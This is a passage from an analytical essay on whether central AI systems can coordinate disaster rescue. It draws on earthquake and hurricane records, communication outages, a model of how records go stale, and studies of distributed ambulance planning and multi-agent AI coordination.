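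Some local knowledge also depends on relationships of trust. One local authority near Kobe had given its volunteer fire corps lists of residents who lived alone, which the corps used effectively in the rescue. A central database could hold a copy of such a list, but it could not make residents willing to be on it or make a crew believe a neighbour who says that a house is empty.

### Who digs people out after an earthquake

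Earthquakes trap many people at once, and researchers can later ask the survivors who got them out. *The 1980 earthquake in southern Italy* (De Bruycker, Greco and colleagues, 1983) reports on a survey of seven badly hit villages near the epicentre, in Irpinia. Local interviewers visited one household in three, chosen at random from the population registers, and asked about 3,619 people. The earthquake had trapped 548 of them, and 192 of those died before anyone could free them.

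The best-known figure from this survey is that fellow villagers pulled out 90% of the victims. People from the same building rescued three quarters of the victims, and nearly all the rescuers used only their hands, a shovel or a ladder. The 90% covers only 159 people who were hurt and later went to a medical centre, so it leaves out everyone who came out unhurt or dead. Other writers have wrongly repeated it as a share of all survivors.

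The survey also shows how quickly the chance of finding someone alive fell:

| Time after the earthquake | People dug out | Alive | Share alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 379 | 333 | 88% |
| Second day | 57 | 20 | 35% |
| Third and fourth days | 35 | 3 | 9% |
| Later | 77 | 0 | 0% |

Delay caused only part of that fall. Rescuers tend to reach the people they can hear first, and some of the 77 may have died in the first minute, though De Bruycker and colleagues did not know how many. Other earthquakes show a similar pattern. *Major Earthquakes of the Past Decade* cites a comparison of this earthquake with those in China in 1976 and Armenia in 1988, in which 85–95% of the people rescued alive came out within 24 hours. But long entrapment was not a major cause of death in the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, in central Italy, according to *Mortality in the L'Aquila (Central Italy) Earthquake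 of 6 April 2009*.

Two estimates of the official services' share of rescues in Kobe differ widely. The researcher Yoshiaki Kawata used questionnaires to estimate that about 35,000 people could not free themselves. Neighbours got out some 27,000 of them, more than 80% alive. Police, firefighters and soldiers got out 7,900 (23%), more than half of them already dead. A fire-science society's survey, which Kashiwa City shares with residents in *自助・共助の大切さ* ("The importance of self-help and mutual aid"), puts the official share at 1.7%. In that survey, 35% of people freed themselves, family members freed 32%, and friends or neighbours freed 28%.

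Kawata's omission of people who freed themselves explains little of the gap, since the rescue teams' share in the survey is still less than 3% without them. Another likely reason is that only survivors could answer the survey, while Kawata's total for the services includes thousands of bodies. Neither figure is precise enough to quote to a decimal place, but in both, family and neighbours account for far more rescues than the services do.

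The people neighbours rescued survived at a higher rate than those firefighters rescued, but neighbours started sooner and probably got the easier cases, so the difference does not show that they were better rescuers. One analysis in the Cabinet Office's collection found that freeing a person from a wooden house in Kobe took an average of 84 person-minutes. Fire crews from Tokyo, who worked on large apartment blocks, needed 21 person-hours for each person.

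Professional teams rescued few of the survivors in other disasters too. *Management of Crush Syndrome Casualties after Disasters* reports that untrained neighbours freed most survivors in Armenia, while Russian experts freed 2.6% and foreign teams less than 1%. It also reports that only 18% of uninjured people in southern Italy joined the rescue work. *Investigating Lushan Earthquake Victims' Individual Behavior Response and Rescue Organization* reports that after the 2013 earthquake in Lushan, China, 82% of surveyed victims got out by themselves and professional teams helped 1%.

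These figures are weaker evidence for premise 2 than they look, because neighbours are close by and start digging at once, which would save lives even if they knew nothing special. Better evidence that their knowledge mattered is that firefighters and police in Kobe asked relatives and neighbours where to dig, then followed the voices. Rescues from tenements took longer than from detached houses, partly because it was hard to tell who was where.

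In Hokudan, a small town close to Kobe, volunteer firefighters and residents had accounted for everybody by the afternoon of the first day. In Kobe, police, soldiers and firefighters began going door to door with the residents' register six days after the earthquake. Kobe was many times larger, so the comparison is imperfect, but it gives some idea of how much work it takes to establish from records who lives where, which neighbours already know.

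Local knowledge also diverted rescuers. Residents stopped crews on their way to one collapsed house and urged them to go to another, and some crews never reached the place they had set out for. The residents were right about their own street, but they could not know whether the next one was worse. Police, firefighters and soldiers also searched some buildings twice. Firefighters later suggested leaving a card on each building after a search, which would have let the next crew see that it had been searched without any central office.

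### Türkiye in February 2023

Disaster response in Türkiye was very centralised when two earthquakes struck the country's south-east on 6 February 2023, at 4:17 a.m. and 1:24 p.m. One government body, the Disaster and Emergency Management Presidency (AFAD), was responsible for coordinating the response, and the other organisations passed their information to it. The earthquakes killed more than 50,000 people in Türkiye and at least 8,476 in Syria.

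AFAD recognised the scale of the disaster quickly. Sari (2024), in *Disaster Management Following the Great Kahramanmaraş Earthquakes in 2023, Türkiye*, reviewed the agency's tweets and press releases from the first 25 days. The agency issued its first press statement 13 minutes after the first earthquake and declared a level-four disaster after 86 minutes, meaning that the country could not cope alone.

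Getting people to the rubble took far longer. AFAD had 13,740 search and rescue workers in the first 24 hours, and officials later counted 38,901 collapsed buildings, so there was about one searcher for every three buildings. The number of searchers passed 31,000 within five days, but by that stage after the Irpinia earthquake, rescuers were finding nobody alive. Snow and damaged roads held up the teams, and Sari describes serious trouble coordinating the volunteers, who eventually numbered more than 270,000. Under any method of assignment, the searchers would have had to leave most buildings until after the first day, so it mattered a great deal which ones they chose to search first.

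Meanwhile, people under the rubble and their relatives were posting addresses on Twitter. Within hours, programmers had gathered on the chat platform Discord to turn these posts into a map called Afetharita ("disaster map"). Elci (2023) reported in *Turkey-Syria earthquakes*, for Euronews, that the network behind the map had more than 21,000 volunteers by the end of that week.

Hugging Face's *Using Machine Learning to Aid Survivors and Race through Time*, written by one of the volunteers, explains how the map worked. Many pleas arrived as screenshots, so a program first converted the images to text. A language model trained on Turkish then picked out the name, telephone number and address. A mapping service turned the address into coordinates, and another model labelled what the person needed, such as food or shelter. The volunteers considered how to tune this last model an ethical question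 as well as a technical one, and they chose to miss as few needs as possible, which normally means accepting more false alarms.

The best check on such reports is Şeker's *Verifying reports of collapsed buildings from twitter aftermaths of earthquakes* (2023). Şeker collected 46,011 tweets from the first 24 hours that mentioned rubble and Hatay, the worst-hit province. About 20,000 seemed to contain an address. Attempts to extract the addresses and convert them to coordinates automatically failed, so Şeker took the 100 most widely shared reports, looked up each address by hand and checked the location against drone photographs.

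Şeker could match 53 reports to an exact building, and 46 of those buildings had collapsed. Most of the other addresses were too vague to locate exactly, but nearly all had rubble within 100 metres. Şeker counted these as correct and calculated an accuracy of about 90%. The figure of 46 out of 53 is more convincing, because in a city with so many ruins a random point might also have rubble within 100 metres. But it covers only the most popular posts, and a photograph of a collapsed building can't show whether anyone inside is alive.

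According to the Hugging Face account, however, false reports of collapsed buildings badly hampered the search. Both findings can be true, because even when only one report in eight is wrong, a team can still spend a morning getting through blocked roads to an undamaged building.

The map's developers shared the data with charities and told Elci that state institutions could have it if they asked. Furkan Kılıç, one of the main developers, said, "We don't know how many lives were saved with this map." To find out, someone would have had to record which addresses a team visited because of the map, whom it found there, and whether neighbours were already digging.

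### What AI can now pool

The volunteers built their map in days, without sleep and with the models of early 2023. An official system could now combine emergency calls, social media posts, satellite images and crews' messages. Software can record and map thousands of pleas for help in the time that staff at a Kobe police station in 1995 needed to write one on a slip of paper and mark it on a residential map.

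This is a serious objection to premise 2 because it weakens Hayek's point about statistics. A language model does not need everyone to fill in the same form. If a caller says the stairs have gone but the kitchen window is open, the system can pass the whole sentence to the crew. Once somebody has put a fact into words or a picture, getting it to the centre is much easier than Hayek supposed.

A humanitarian organisation has piloted such a system, an "AI Situation Room" described in *From Data to Decisions* (Pizzini, Rukundo and Chataigner, 2026). It scans mixed sources, compares them, offers alternative interpretations and attaches a level of confidence to each, with human analysts checking at critical stages. The paper reports that the system reduced analysts' overload but gives no figures.

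Published results for reading disaster posts vary a lot. In *AI-Driven Disaster Response and Displacement Monitoring*, Al-Emadi, Imran and colleagues (2026) processed 94 million tweets for the United Nations Development Programme, all from the month after the Türkiye earthquakes. About two million mentioned a specific place. The researchers tested a language model on 500 of these, measuring precision (the share of flagged posts that belonged to the category) and recall (the share of posts in the category that the model found).

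| Type of post | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| General requests for help | 55% | 48% |
| Reports of missing people | 52% | 99% |
| Requests for or offers of shelter | 73% | 40% |

The model missed more than half of the general requests for help, with a score of 51 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall. *Tweets Under the Rubble* (2023), which describes another tool for the same earthquakes, reports an equivalent score of 98 for recognising calls for help. The gap is probably due largely to how each team chose and labelled its test posts, so neither score predicts how a system would do in the next disaster. Al-Emadi and colleagues also used a fairly small model from 2024. Current models should misclassify fewer posts, and a case against central AI that relied on such errors would get weaker as models improve.

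### Damage maps from drones

Drone images have an advantage over posts because nobody in the damaged building has to send anything, but their volume is a problem. Drone teams at recent American disasters collected between 47 and 369 gigabytes of images a day and often had to carry them to decision-makers by hand. Manzini, Perali and Murphy built a model to examine such images and used it in Florida after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024 (*Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*, 2025).

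Their software lays known building outlines over the drone picture. The model labels every pixel with one of five levels of damage, and the software adds up the pixels inside each outline to rate the building. It assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes. On disasters that it had not seen in training, it scored 0.554 on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing got 0.175. When an outline did not line up with the picture, the software could rate the lawn beside a house instead of the house. Such misalignments cut performance by at least 39%, and people had to correct them by hand. Members of the research team also inspected every result before emergency managers received it.

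Emergency managers were surprisingly tolerant of errors. When Manzini and colleagues trained 91 practitioners from 57 agencies, the practitioners asked only one question about how the team had evaluated the model. They cared more about whether the output would fit the software they already used. Manzini said in Data-Smart City Solutions' *How AI Helps Cities Manage Disaster Response Data* that practitioners in tabletop exercises in Florida were open to working with 50% accuracy if they got the information within a day. If accuracy means choosing the right one of five damage levels, 50% is much better than guessing, and it may also be better than having no information until the day after.

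Whether 50% is good enough depends on the kind of errors the model makes. *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* (2025) describes how practitioners used a similar model for roads during the same hurricanes. They immediately inspected roads that the model marked as damaged and largely ignored the "clear" labels. This meant that they checked false alarms, but a washed-out road labeled "clear" could go unnoticed until a truck reached it. Practitioners tolerated that second kind of error far less.

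An exercise also measures what people say they would accept, and Manzini and colleagues had not yet measured whether the model improved any decision in a real disaster. The acceptable delay depends on the task. A damage map that arrives within a day is useful for clearing roads and planning repairs, but in Irpinia 94% of the trapped people who survived were already out by then.

### Undamaged roofs and silent villages

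A camera above a street can show that a roof is missing, but not that the family left for a cousin's house yesterday, or that the woman next door, whose roof is intact, can't run her oxygen machine because the power is off. Even the damage is not always clear from the air. Manzini and colleagues note that damage labels from aerial pictures differ from those made during ground inspections. In UCP Knowledge Network's *Responsible AI for Disaster Management*, Tina Comes, who studies crisis management at TU Delft, suggests that AI could go beyond detecting damage to show how a disaster affects people's livelihoods. It would still need information about those people, much of which would have to come from them.

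A damage map also depends on where people send the cameras. *Challenges and Research Directions* (2025) reports that in Florida the agencies in charge sent out drones for their own purposes, and the damage model was given whatever images they took. A map made this way is most complete in the places officials already thought worth checking.

The places that most need help may be the least able to ask for it. According to an eyewitness account from ISRM, an institute for risk managers, a police officer in the village of Balvano told headquarters on the night of the Irpinia earthquake that the village was in ruins. Then the line went dead, and nobody knew how the other hill villages were doing. Pictures can show damage that people on the ground are unable to report. A newspaper report from the following days, *Heartbreak hunt through 'quake rubble continues*, describes aerial film on television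 that showed dozens of isolated towns in ruins while many villages were still waiting for aid.

Social media reaches more people than one police telephone, but it does not reach them equally. Türkiye had 16.1 million Twitter users in 2022, fewer than one person in five. Others depended on somebody with an account to post for them, and a plea spread further if that person had many followers. When the government temporarily blocked Twitter two days after the earthquakes, citing disinformation, the block also disrupted the software that collected the posts. Al-Emadi and colleagues left Syria, which had about one in seven of the deaths, out of their analysis because they had too few posts from there.

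### A map that sends help to the wrong district

Suppose an earthquake hits a city with three districts and fourteen rescue teams. The Harbour and University districts still have phone service. Hillside, an old quarter of concrete apartment blocks, has lost its phone mast, and only a few people there get a message out. The central system reads every message and merges duplicates without error, then assigns teams in proportion to the requests.

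| District | People trapped | Share whose request gets through | Requests on the map | Teams, by requests | Teams, by people trapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 60 | 50% | 30 | 6 | 3 |
| University | 40 | 75% | 30 | 6 | 2 |
| Hillside | 200 | 5% | 10 | 2 | 9 |

Hillside has two thirds of the trapped people but gets one seventh of the teams, even though every request on the map is true. The number of requests from each area is the number of people trapped there multiplied by the share whose requests get through, and the system assigns teams as if that share were the same everywhere. A model that read the requests more accurately would not change the allocation, because it still would not receive the missing ones.

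The system could improve its estimates by dividing each district's requests by the estimated share of trapped people whose requests get through. For Hillside, 10 divided by 0.05 gives the correct 200, but the system would have to guess the 5%. If the true share could be anywhere from 2% to 10%, between 100 and 500 people could be trapped. If no messages get out, the system has no requests on which to base an estimate.

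The system could also compare the number of requests from Hillside with what it would expect from the district's population, its buildings and the strength of the shaking, then flag the district if the number is unusually low. Any central system should do this. But a low number may mean that the buildings held, that the residents left, or that they are alive with no way to call. Someone has to find out which, either by sending a drone or by asking a person who is there.

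Imagine that a volunteer fire captain walks out of Hillside and reaches a working radio at 9:40. A dispatcher could do little with a true but vague report such as "It's terrible up here, send everyone." To make a useful correction, the captain would explain that the phone mast is down, so that nobody takes the silence for safety. The captain would also separate what he or she saw from what others said: the captain has walked four of the nine streets since eight o'clock, and neighbours there have named 90 people missing under the rubble. If the other five streets are similar, about 200 people are missing in all. The captain would then report the work under way and what is lacking, perhaps that sixty residents are digging by hand and can't cut through concrete. Dispatchers would also need a way in that outsiders can find, such as the track behind the cemetery, and a warning that only small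 trucks will fit.

If the software files the captain's message as one more request, Hillside's count goes from ten to eleven and the assignments hardly change. The dispatcher needs a way to enter the report as a replacement for the estimate for the whole district. The dispatcher also has to decide how much to trust the report, since the captain may have gone to the worst streets first. This is easier if the two have trained together. Even with a perfect report from Hillside, the dispatcher can't determine how many teams should leave Harbour, because the captain hasn't seen conditions there.

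## Communication breakdown and outdated information

The fire captain had to walk out of Hillside to find a working radio. According to premise 3 of the argument against central decisions, responders should expect such failures in the links that would carry local knowledge to the centre. Records from major disasters largely support this premise. But links fail in several ways, and a remedy for one kind of failure may not help with another.

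### Four ways a link can fail

The link between a crew and the coordinator can fail completely, as when a boat's radio dies or the only phone mast in the valley loses power. It can also be slow, so that messages arrive late or only small ones get through, and a crew can send a text but not a drone picture. An overloaded link has so many users that each has to wait for a turn. Even when the link works, a message may be wrong or go unread. A crew may forget to press the button that marks it as busy, or the coordinator may send another boat toward a fallen bridge without having opened a crew's warning about it.

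Wrong and unread messages are especially dangerous for a central system because there is no visible sign of failure. The coordinator can stop relying on a rescue boat that goes silent, but has no reason to doubt a screen that shows a boat free beside a bridge when it left twenty minutes ago with six passengers. Wrong vehicle records of this kind contributed to the failure of London's ambulance dispatch system in 1992.

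### Outages after Katrina, Maria and Helene

After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, appointed a group of experts, the Katrina Panel, to examine the damage. According to the panel's *Report and Recommendations of the Independent Panel* (2006), the storm and flooding knocked out more than three million telephone lines and 38 emergency call centres in Louisiana, Mississippi and Alabama. More than a thousand mobile phone sites were also knocked out, according to remarks from the FCC.

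Most of the call centres were working again by September 9, eleven days after the storm reached Louisiana. But *A Failure of Initiative*, the report of a congressional inquiry, found that two centres in Louisiana were still out after thirty days, and that more than 260,000 lines were out on September 28. Inland areas generally kept their emergency communications or soon recovered them.

Responders who still had radios had other problems. In and around New Orleans, more than 2,000 police officers, firefighters and ambulance staff had to share three frequencies. At ten seconds each, one round of position reports would have taken nearly two hours. Biloxi moved its call centre before the storm, but the new site lacked full 911 capabilities, so staff had trouble routing calls to the right agencies. Some responders who received satellite phones thought the phones were broken because nobody had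 explained the special dialling procedure.

Hurricane Maria did even more damage to mobile service when it struck Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands in September 2017. *FCC Assisted in Hurricane Maria Network Restoration* (2021), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), states that 96% of cell sites in Puerto Rico and 77% in the Virgin Islands were out of service at the worst point. The FCC collected outage reports for 182 days, longer than ever before. Four months after the storm, about 8% of Puerto Rico still had no working cell sites, according to The Register (2018).

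Some of the sites that came back provided only a slow link because fluctuating power kept them below full capacity. The FCC's reporting system recorded whether equipment was operating, but not how well the service worked. An official reading those reports could have counted a district as reconnected when its residents could barely get a message out. The FCC also published 107 status reports in English and 79 in Spanish on its website, but its officials did not know how many people on the islands could read them.

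In September 2024, Hurricane Helene knocked out most cell sites in several mountain counties of western North Carolina, where floods washed away roads and the cables that ran beside them. Most repairs took days or weeks.

Power loss was often a bigger problem than wind damage. The tower industry told the Katrina Panel that less than 1% of towers in the path of the 2005 hurricanes suffered structural damage. But emergency radio stations typically had only enough generator fuel for 24 to 48 hours, and portable radios ran for only 8 to 10 hours on a battery. In New Orleans, floodwater kept fuel from reaching a telephone switch critical for routing 911 calls, and it was out from September 4 to 21. In Puerto Rico, the share of cell-site outages that GAO attributed to lack of power rose from 49% in September to 79% in October.

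A network can therefore survive a storm and fail the next day. This delay makes central systems slightly more useful than the outage figures suggest, because some links may last through the first hours, when rescuers have the best chance of finding people alive. However, a system that works on the first evening is poor evidence that it will work the next morning.

These hurricanes are extreme cases, and premise 3 does not hold equally everywhere. After the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye, thousands of people posted their addresses from the affected area. A fair version of the premise is that links often fail where the damage is worst and may stay down for days or months. A system built for this would need to keep coordinating the districts it can reach without treating its records of the other districts as current.

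### The tsunami warnings of March 2011

During Japan's Tōhoku earthquake and tsunami on March 11, 2011, a central office quickly provided information that nobody on the coast could have produced, but it gave many people a dangerously wrong picture of the situation.

The earthquake began at 2:46 p.m. Three minutes later, the Japan Meteorological Agency issued a tsunami warning, with expected heights of 6 metres for Miyagi prefecture and 3 metres for Iwate and Fukushima. The agency had to estimate the earthquake's size from the first few minutes of shaking, and its method could not properly measure one so large. Its first estimate was magnitude 7.9. The final figure was 9.0, which means the earthquake released about 45 times as much energy as the agency had assumed.

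Offshore buoys then showed that the sea was rising far more than expected. At 3:14 p.m. the agency raised its forecast to at least 10 metres for Miyagi and 6 metres for Iwate and Fukushima, and about 15 minutes later it raised those two to at least 10 metres as well. By then large waves were already reaching parts of the coast. The earthquake had cut the power, so many people who had heard the first forecast on television never heard the corrections. Some of them had concluded from a forecast of 3 metres that their sea wall would protect them.

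Villagers needed the central warning because they could not measure the earthquake themselves, and the first message correctly told them that a major tsunami was coming. If the agency had waited for a better estimate, many of them would not have had time to escape. Its mistake was to include a precise height in a message that it might be unable to correct.

In 2013 the agency changed its first warning for earthquakes that may be too large to measure quickly. The warning now describes the expected wave as "huge" and gives no height, so people who miss every later message do not rely on a falsely reassuring number.

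Before the disaster, teachers in the city of Kamaishi had taught schoolchildren a similar rule, which was not to trust the official hazard map and to keep climbing if they could. Many ran uphill without waiting for instructions, then moved again when the first refuge looked unsafe, and nearly all of the city's roughly 3,000 schoolchildren survived. Such a rule is valuable because it remains safe when the next message doesn't arrive, but it isn't a reason to ignore warnings.

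An AI system that sends Boat 4 down Mill Street based on an early flood forecast may need to withdraw the order ten minutes later. If the network is failing and the correction never reaches the crew, an order that includes its reason and an expiry time gives them some protection. For example, the order could be "Use Mill Street until 9:20, provided the water is below the shop windows".

### Software that needs a connection

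Most AI products for emergency managers would stop working in the conditions that Puerto Rico faced. Jensen and colleagues classified the products in their catalogue by how much they depend on a connection:

| Connection needed | Share of products |
|---|---|
| Continuous connection | 78% |
| Can tolerate brief interruptions | 11% |
| Can work fully offline | 10% |

Roughly 920 of the 1,179 products depend on a continuous connection. One reason is that 88% are available as cloud services, which run on the seller's computers. A county can lose access to such a product even if its own internet connection survives, because the seller's servers may be overloaded or hit by the same storm. Technical help may also be hard to reach, as 68% of the companies do not advertise 24-hour support.

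These percentages come from public descriptions of the products, not from tests of how they work offline. Some cloud services have offline modes that their main advertising does not mention. Jensen and colleagues suggest that buyers ask what happens if the connection drops for ten minutes or for a day. An emergency manager could test the ten-minute case in an exercise by switching off the router.

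Parts of the same product may respond differently when a connection fails. A damage map, for example, might stay on the screen but stop receiving new reports. This can be more dangerous than a blank screen if the map does not show when it was last updated.

### Satellite links and models on local machines

Premise 3 is harder to defend now that satellite internet is cheap and portable. After Hurricane Helene, aid workers and officials brought Starlink terminals into western North Carolina, where they could connect a fire station or shelter without waiting for cable repairs. Some residents sent messages by satellite from ordinary iPhones. In October 2024, the FCC gave SpaceX and T-Mobile emergency permission to connect phones in the affected area directly to Starlink satellites. The companies provided the same kind of service during the Los Angeles fires of January 2025.

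This is strong evidence that a valley can lose every phone mast in a disaster without being cut off completely, but weaker evidence that a central AI system would have received the information it needed. The emergency phone service carried mainly alerts and text messages, and SpaceX offered it on a best-effort basis because its satellite network was incomplete. A text could report that a bridge had fallen, but the link could not have carried the hundreds of gigabytes of images that drone teams collect in a day.

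The Katrina Panel found that satellite networks remained usable throughout the affected region in 2005, although many additional users strained them. Too few agencies had the equipment, and too few people knew how to use it. Cheap terminals and ordinary phones have greatly reduced both problems, but they still need electricity, and a single fault can now cut off many places at once. In July 2025, a software fault interrupted Starlink service around the world for more than two hours.

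Another remedy is to run the AI on a computer in the fire station or the command vehicle. In *Disaster Management in the Era of Agentic AI Systems*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) propose Disaster Copilot, a system in which one program coordinates several specialised ones that forecast risks, follow the situation and assess damage. They want the coordinating program to be able to run on local devices so that it keeps working where resources are limited. The paper presents a design and a development roadmap, but no evidence yet from a disaster.

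A local model would solve part of the problem, since it could still translate a caller's words, read photographs from a crew's own drone, or suggest a route on a stored map. But a program on a laptop in Harbour would have no record that a boat in Hillside had broken down unless somebody brought the news and entered it. Of the products Jensen and colleagues found, 44% need a steady supply of data from their users. If the link failed, a local copy of such a product would keep calculating with the records it already had.

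Satellites and local machines have therefore made it much less likely that a district will have no link or no software. They help less with overload, and hardly at all when a crew reports the wrong street. Premise 3 now depends more on whether the information is recent and correct than on whether a signal can get out.

### How old can a record be?

A simple model can help to show when outdated information makes a central assignment worse than none. Its numbers are invented for illustration.

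Suppose that a central assignment gets a boat to a call 4 minutes sooner than if the crews had chosen for themselves, provided that the central record of the boat is right. If the record is wrong, the assignment costs 10 minutes, because the crew has to discover the mistake, report it and wait for another order. Let p be the chance that the record is right. The average saving in minutes is then:

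4p − 10(1 − p) = 14p − 10

This is positive only when p is greater than 10/14, or about 71%. A central system can therefore be wrong more than a quarter of the time and still help on average, but one that is right only 65% of the time would do more harm than good.

Records also become less reliable with age. Suppose every record is right when it is made, stays right for 30 minutes on average, and, while still right, is equally likely to become wrong at any moment. The chance that it is still right after τ minutes is then exp(−τ/30).

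| Age of record | Chance it is right | Average effect of a central assignment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 100% | Saves 4.0 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 85% | Saves 1.9 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 72% | Makes almost no difference |
| 15 minutes | 61% | Loses 1.5 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 51% | Loses 2.8 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 37% | Loses 4.8 minutes |

The advantage ends when exp(−τ/30) equals 10/14. Solving for τ gives 30 × ln(1.4), or about 10 minutes.

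The limit depends heavily on how quickly the situation changes. If boat records stayed accurate for 10 minutes on average instead of 30, the advantage would end after about 3 minutes. If crews could reject a bad order at once, so that a mistake wasted 4 minutes instead of 10, the limit would rise to about 21 minutes. Some facts also go out of date faster than others. A hospital's recorded location may stay correct for decades and a report of a fallen bridge for weeks, but a moving boat's recorded position may be wrong within a minute.

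A system could also ask the crew to confirm its position before giving the order. If asking takes one minute and the crew chooses its own call when the record is wrong, the average time saved becomes 4p − 1 minutes. With the original 30-minute average, the best policy would be to give the order at once if the record is less than about 3 minutes old, ask first if it is between 3 and 42 minutes old, and leave the choice to the crew after that. Asking requires a connection, so if the connection is lost, the system can't get a fresh record or use the easiest way to check an old one.

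The model overestimates central systems because it assumes that records go out of date independently. When a mast fails in Hillside, every record from Hillside starts to age at once. A system might have correct records for 90% of its boats while nearly all its records are wrong in the district with the most people trapped. Average accuracy across the city would hide this, so the system should show the age of the records for each district.

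The model also understates the value of central systems if crews that lose the link have to guess too. If all six boats would otherwise head for the care home, an order based on a 15-minute-old record could still be better than no order.

### Plans made by a centre, a region or each crew

Computer scientists have tried to design planning systems that depend less on the centre. Most of their evidence comes from ambulance services on ordinary days, when the main problem is deciding where free ambulances should wait for the next call.

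Pettet, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2020) note in *On Algorithmic Decision Procedures in Emergency Response Systems* that twenty ambulances can occupy thirty waiting places in about 7 × 10²⁵ ways if each place holds one, which is too many for a central program to examine. If the laptop already in each ambulance plans only for that ambulance, it has just thirty places to consider.

In Pettet and colleagues' method, each ambulance's program simulates many possible sequences of future accidents and estimates how quickly the ambulances would respond if that ambulance moved to each place. The researchers tested two assumptions about what the other ambulances would do: that they would stay where they were, and that they would move according to a rule based on how often accidents happen nearby. In tests where the programs were given all the future accidents, the cruder assumption that the others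 would stay put gave faster responses.

One simulation used 26 ambulances and 2,728 real traffic accidents from Nashville, Tennessee. With suitable settings, moving ambulances between calls reduced both the average response time and its variation, compared with leaving them at fixed stations. The system still sent the nearest free ambulance to each accident.

This design is only partly distributed. Each ambulance sends a ranked list of moves to a central program, which makes the final choice to avoid sending two ambulances to the same place. A short list might get through on a slow link, but not if the link is lost. The results show that ambulances can share the work of planning, but the simulation did not cut any links, so it did not test how well they would manage without contact with the central program.

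A year later, the group had become more doubtful about letting each vehicle plan for itself. Pettet, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Planning for Dynamic Resource Allocation in Smart and Connected Communities*, note that city ambulances usually have reliable networks, and that an ambulance planning for itself can guess wrongly about the others. They instead divided Nashville into five to seven regions. A regional planner chose where the ambulances in its region waited, and a planner above it moved ambulances between regions when one had too few.

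Their results give a rough idea of what the top planner adds:

| Simulated conditions | Gain from regional planners alone | Gain with the top planner added |
|---|---|---|
| Accident rates change during the day | 18.6 seconds | 21.6 seconds |
| Three ambulances fail at once | About 60 seconds | About 82 seconds |

The gains are reductions in average response time compared with fixed stations. When accident rates changed but every ambulance worked, the regional planners achieved most of the gain without the top planner. The top planner became more valuable when ambulances were missing and one region needed to borrow from another, which fits the case for central decisions when help is scarce. The results also suggest that a city could lose contact with its top planner and keep much of the benefit, as long as links within each region survived. This is an inference, because the simulation included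 vehicle failures but not communication failures.

Calculating a new arrangement took three minutes on average. That delay hardly matters for an idle ambulance that will wait at its new location for an hour, but for a rescue boat in the illustrative model, it would use up nearly a third of the time before the central record became too old to help.

Other work in this field recommends distributed planning for disasters more firmly than the tests justify. *A Review of Incident Prediction, Resource Allocation, and Dispatch Models* (2020) calls planning with locally available information "promising" where an event might destroy communications. *Designing Decision Support Systems for Emergency Response* (Pettet, Baxter and colleagues, 2022) makes the stronger claim that disasters can make central planning and cloud services infeasible. The outage figures make this plausible, but neither paper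 measures how distributed planning would perform after such an outage.

Recent experiments with language models give a reason to be careful about removing a central coordinator. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one AI agent serving several people with a team of agents, one for each person. It tested up to five advanced models in 77 scenarios, in which the agents had to share a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for releasing software. The single agent produced better results for the group in all four settings.

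Of these tasks, sharing the computing budget is most like having six boats for forty calls, because there was too little for everyone and the agents had to decide which jobs mattered most. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, compared with 30% for teams whose agents could exchange messages and 7% for teams whose agents could not. Agents in larger teams were also more passive: with another model, Claude Sonnet 5, the share that ever took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

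Unread messages caused problems even though the communication links worked. In the group orders and bookings, one person had a particular request, such as eating early because of a medicine. The agent that placed the final order had been sent this request in at least 94% of cases, but had it in view when it acted in only 47% to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues then reran cases in which Opus 5 teams had failed. With no changes, the teams honoured the request in 45.5% of reruns. When the software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, they honoured it in 73.1%.

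These results are evidence against leaving a group of AI agents to coordinate among themselves, but they are not a fair test of premise 3. The single agent received every person's request directly, whereas a disaster may cut off those requests. The single agent's advantage also depended on how the team was organised. When Paliskara and colleagues added a leader that ranked jobs by value, teams serving four or eight people did better than the single agent. In the clinic, better instructions raised the success of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%.

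The clinic results also offer some support for centralizing information without centralizing decisions. Opus 5 agents that could read shared patient notes but not message one another succeeded in 81.0% of cases, compared with 69.5% for those that had both notes and messages. A shared record may sometimes coordinate a team better than conversation, though this result did not hold for every model.

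Shared information can also make everyone do the same thing. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between two services, A and B. An old report listed A as having no capacity, but the agents also saw a newer record of a successful job there. In all 24 runs of one test with the model Haiku, every agent chose A. A completed six jobs and B went unused, although the group could have completed eight by splitting up. Each agent reacted sensibly to the new evidence, but they all had the same evidence and could not see one another's choices.

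Rescue crews could make the same mistake if identical software on every boat recommended the same newly reopened street. The effect might be weaker because crews are less alike than copies of a model and can look around. But running a separate copy of the AI on each boat would not by itself produce sensible local decisions. The copies would need a way to divide the work, such as a list of streets for each crew, and people would have to agree on it before they lost contact.

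A useful experiment would give central, regional and individual planners the same disaster, then cut communication links, delay messages and leave some records uncorrected. It would measure how many people each arrangement reached and how long they waited. Based on the boat model, the central planner should do best while its records are fresh, but the regional and individual planners should outperform it as those records become outdated, provided they can still see what is happening nearby.

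## The London ambulance dispatch failure of 1992

On 26 October 1992, the London Ambulance Service began letting a computer choose ambulances for the whole city, although many of its ambulance records were wrong. At the worst point that day, 999 callers waited about 10 minutes on average for an answer. No storm had struck, the telephone network was working, and the service carried fewer patients than on an average October day. The case therefore tests a central system under much easier conditions than a disaster would.

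The fullest account is South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993). The authority was responsible for the ambulance service, but it appointed three outsiders to run the inquiry: the head of another ambulance service, a computer auditor and a former chief conciliator of labour disputes. They criticised nearly everyone involved, including the authority.

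### Working with paper copies

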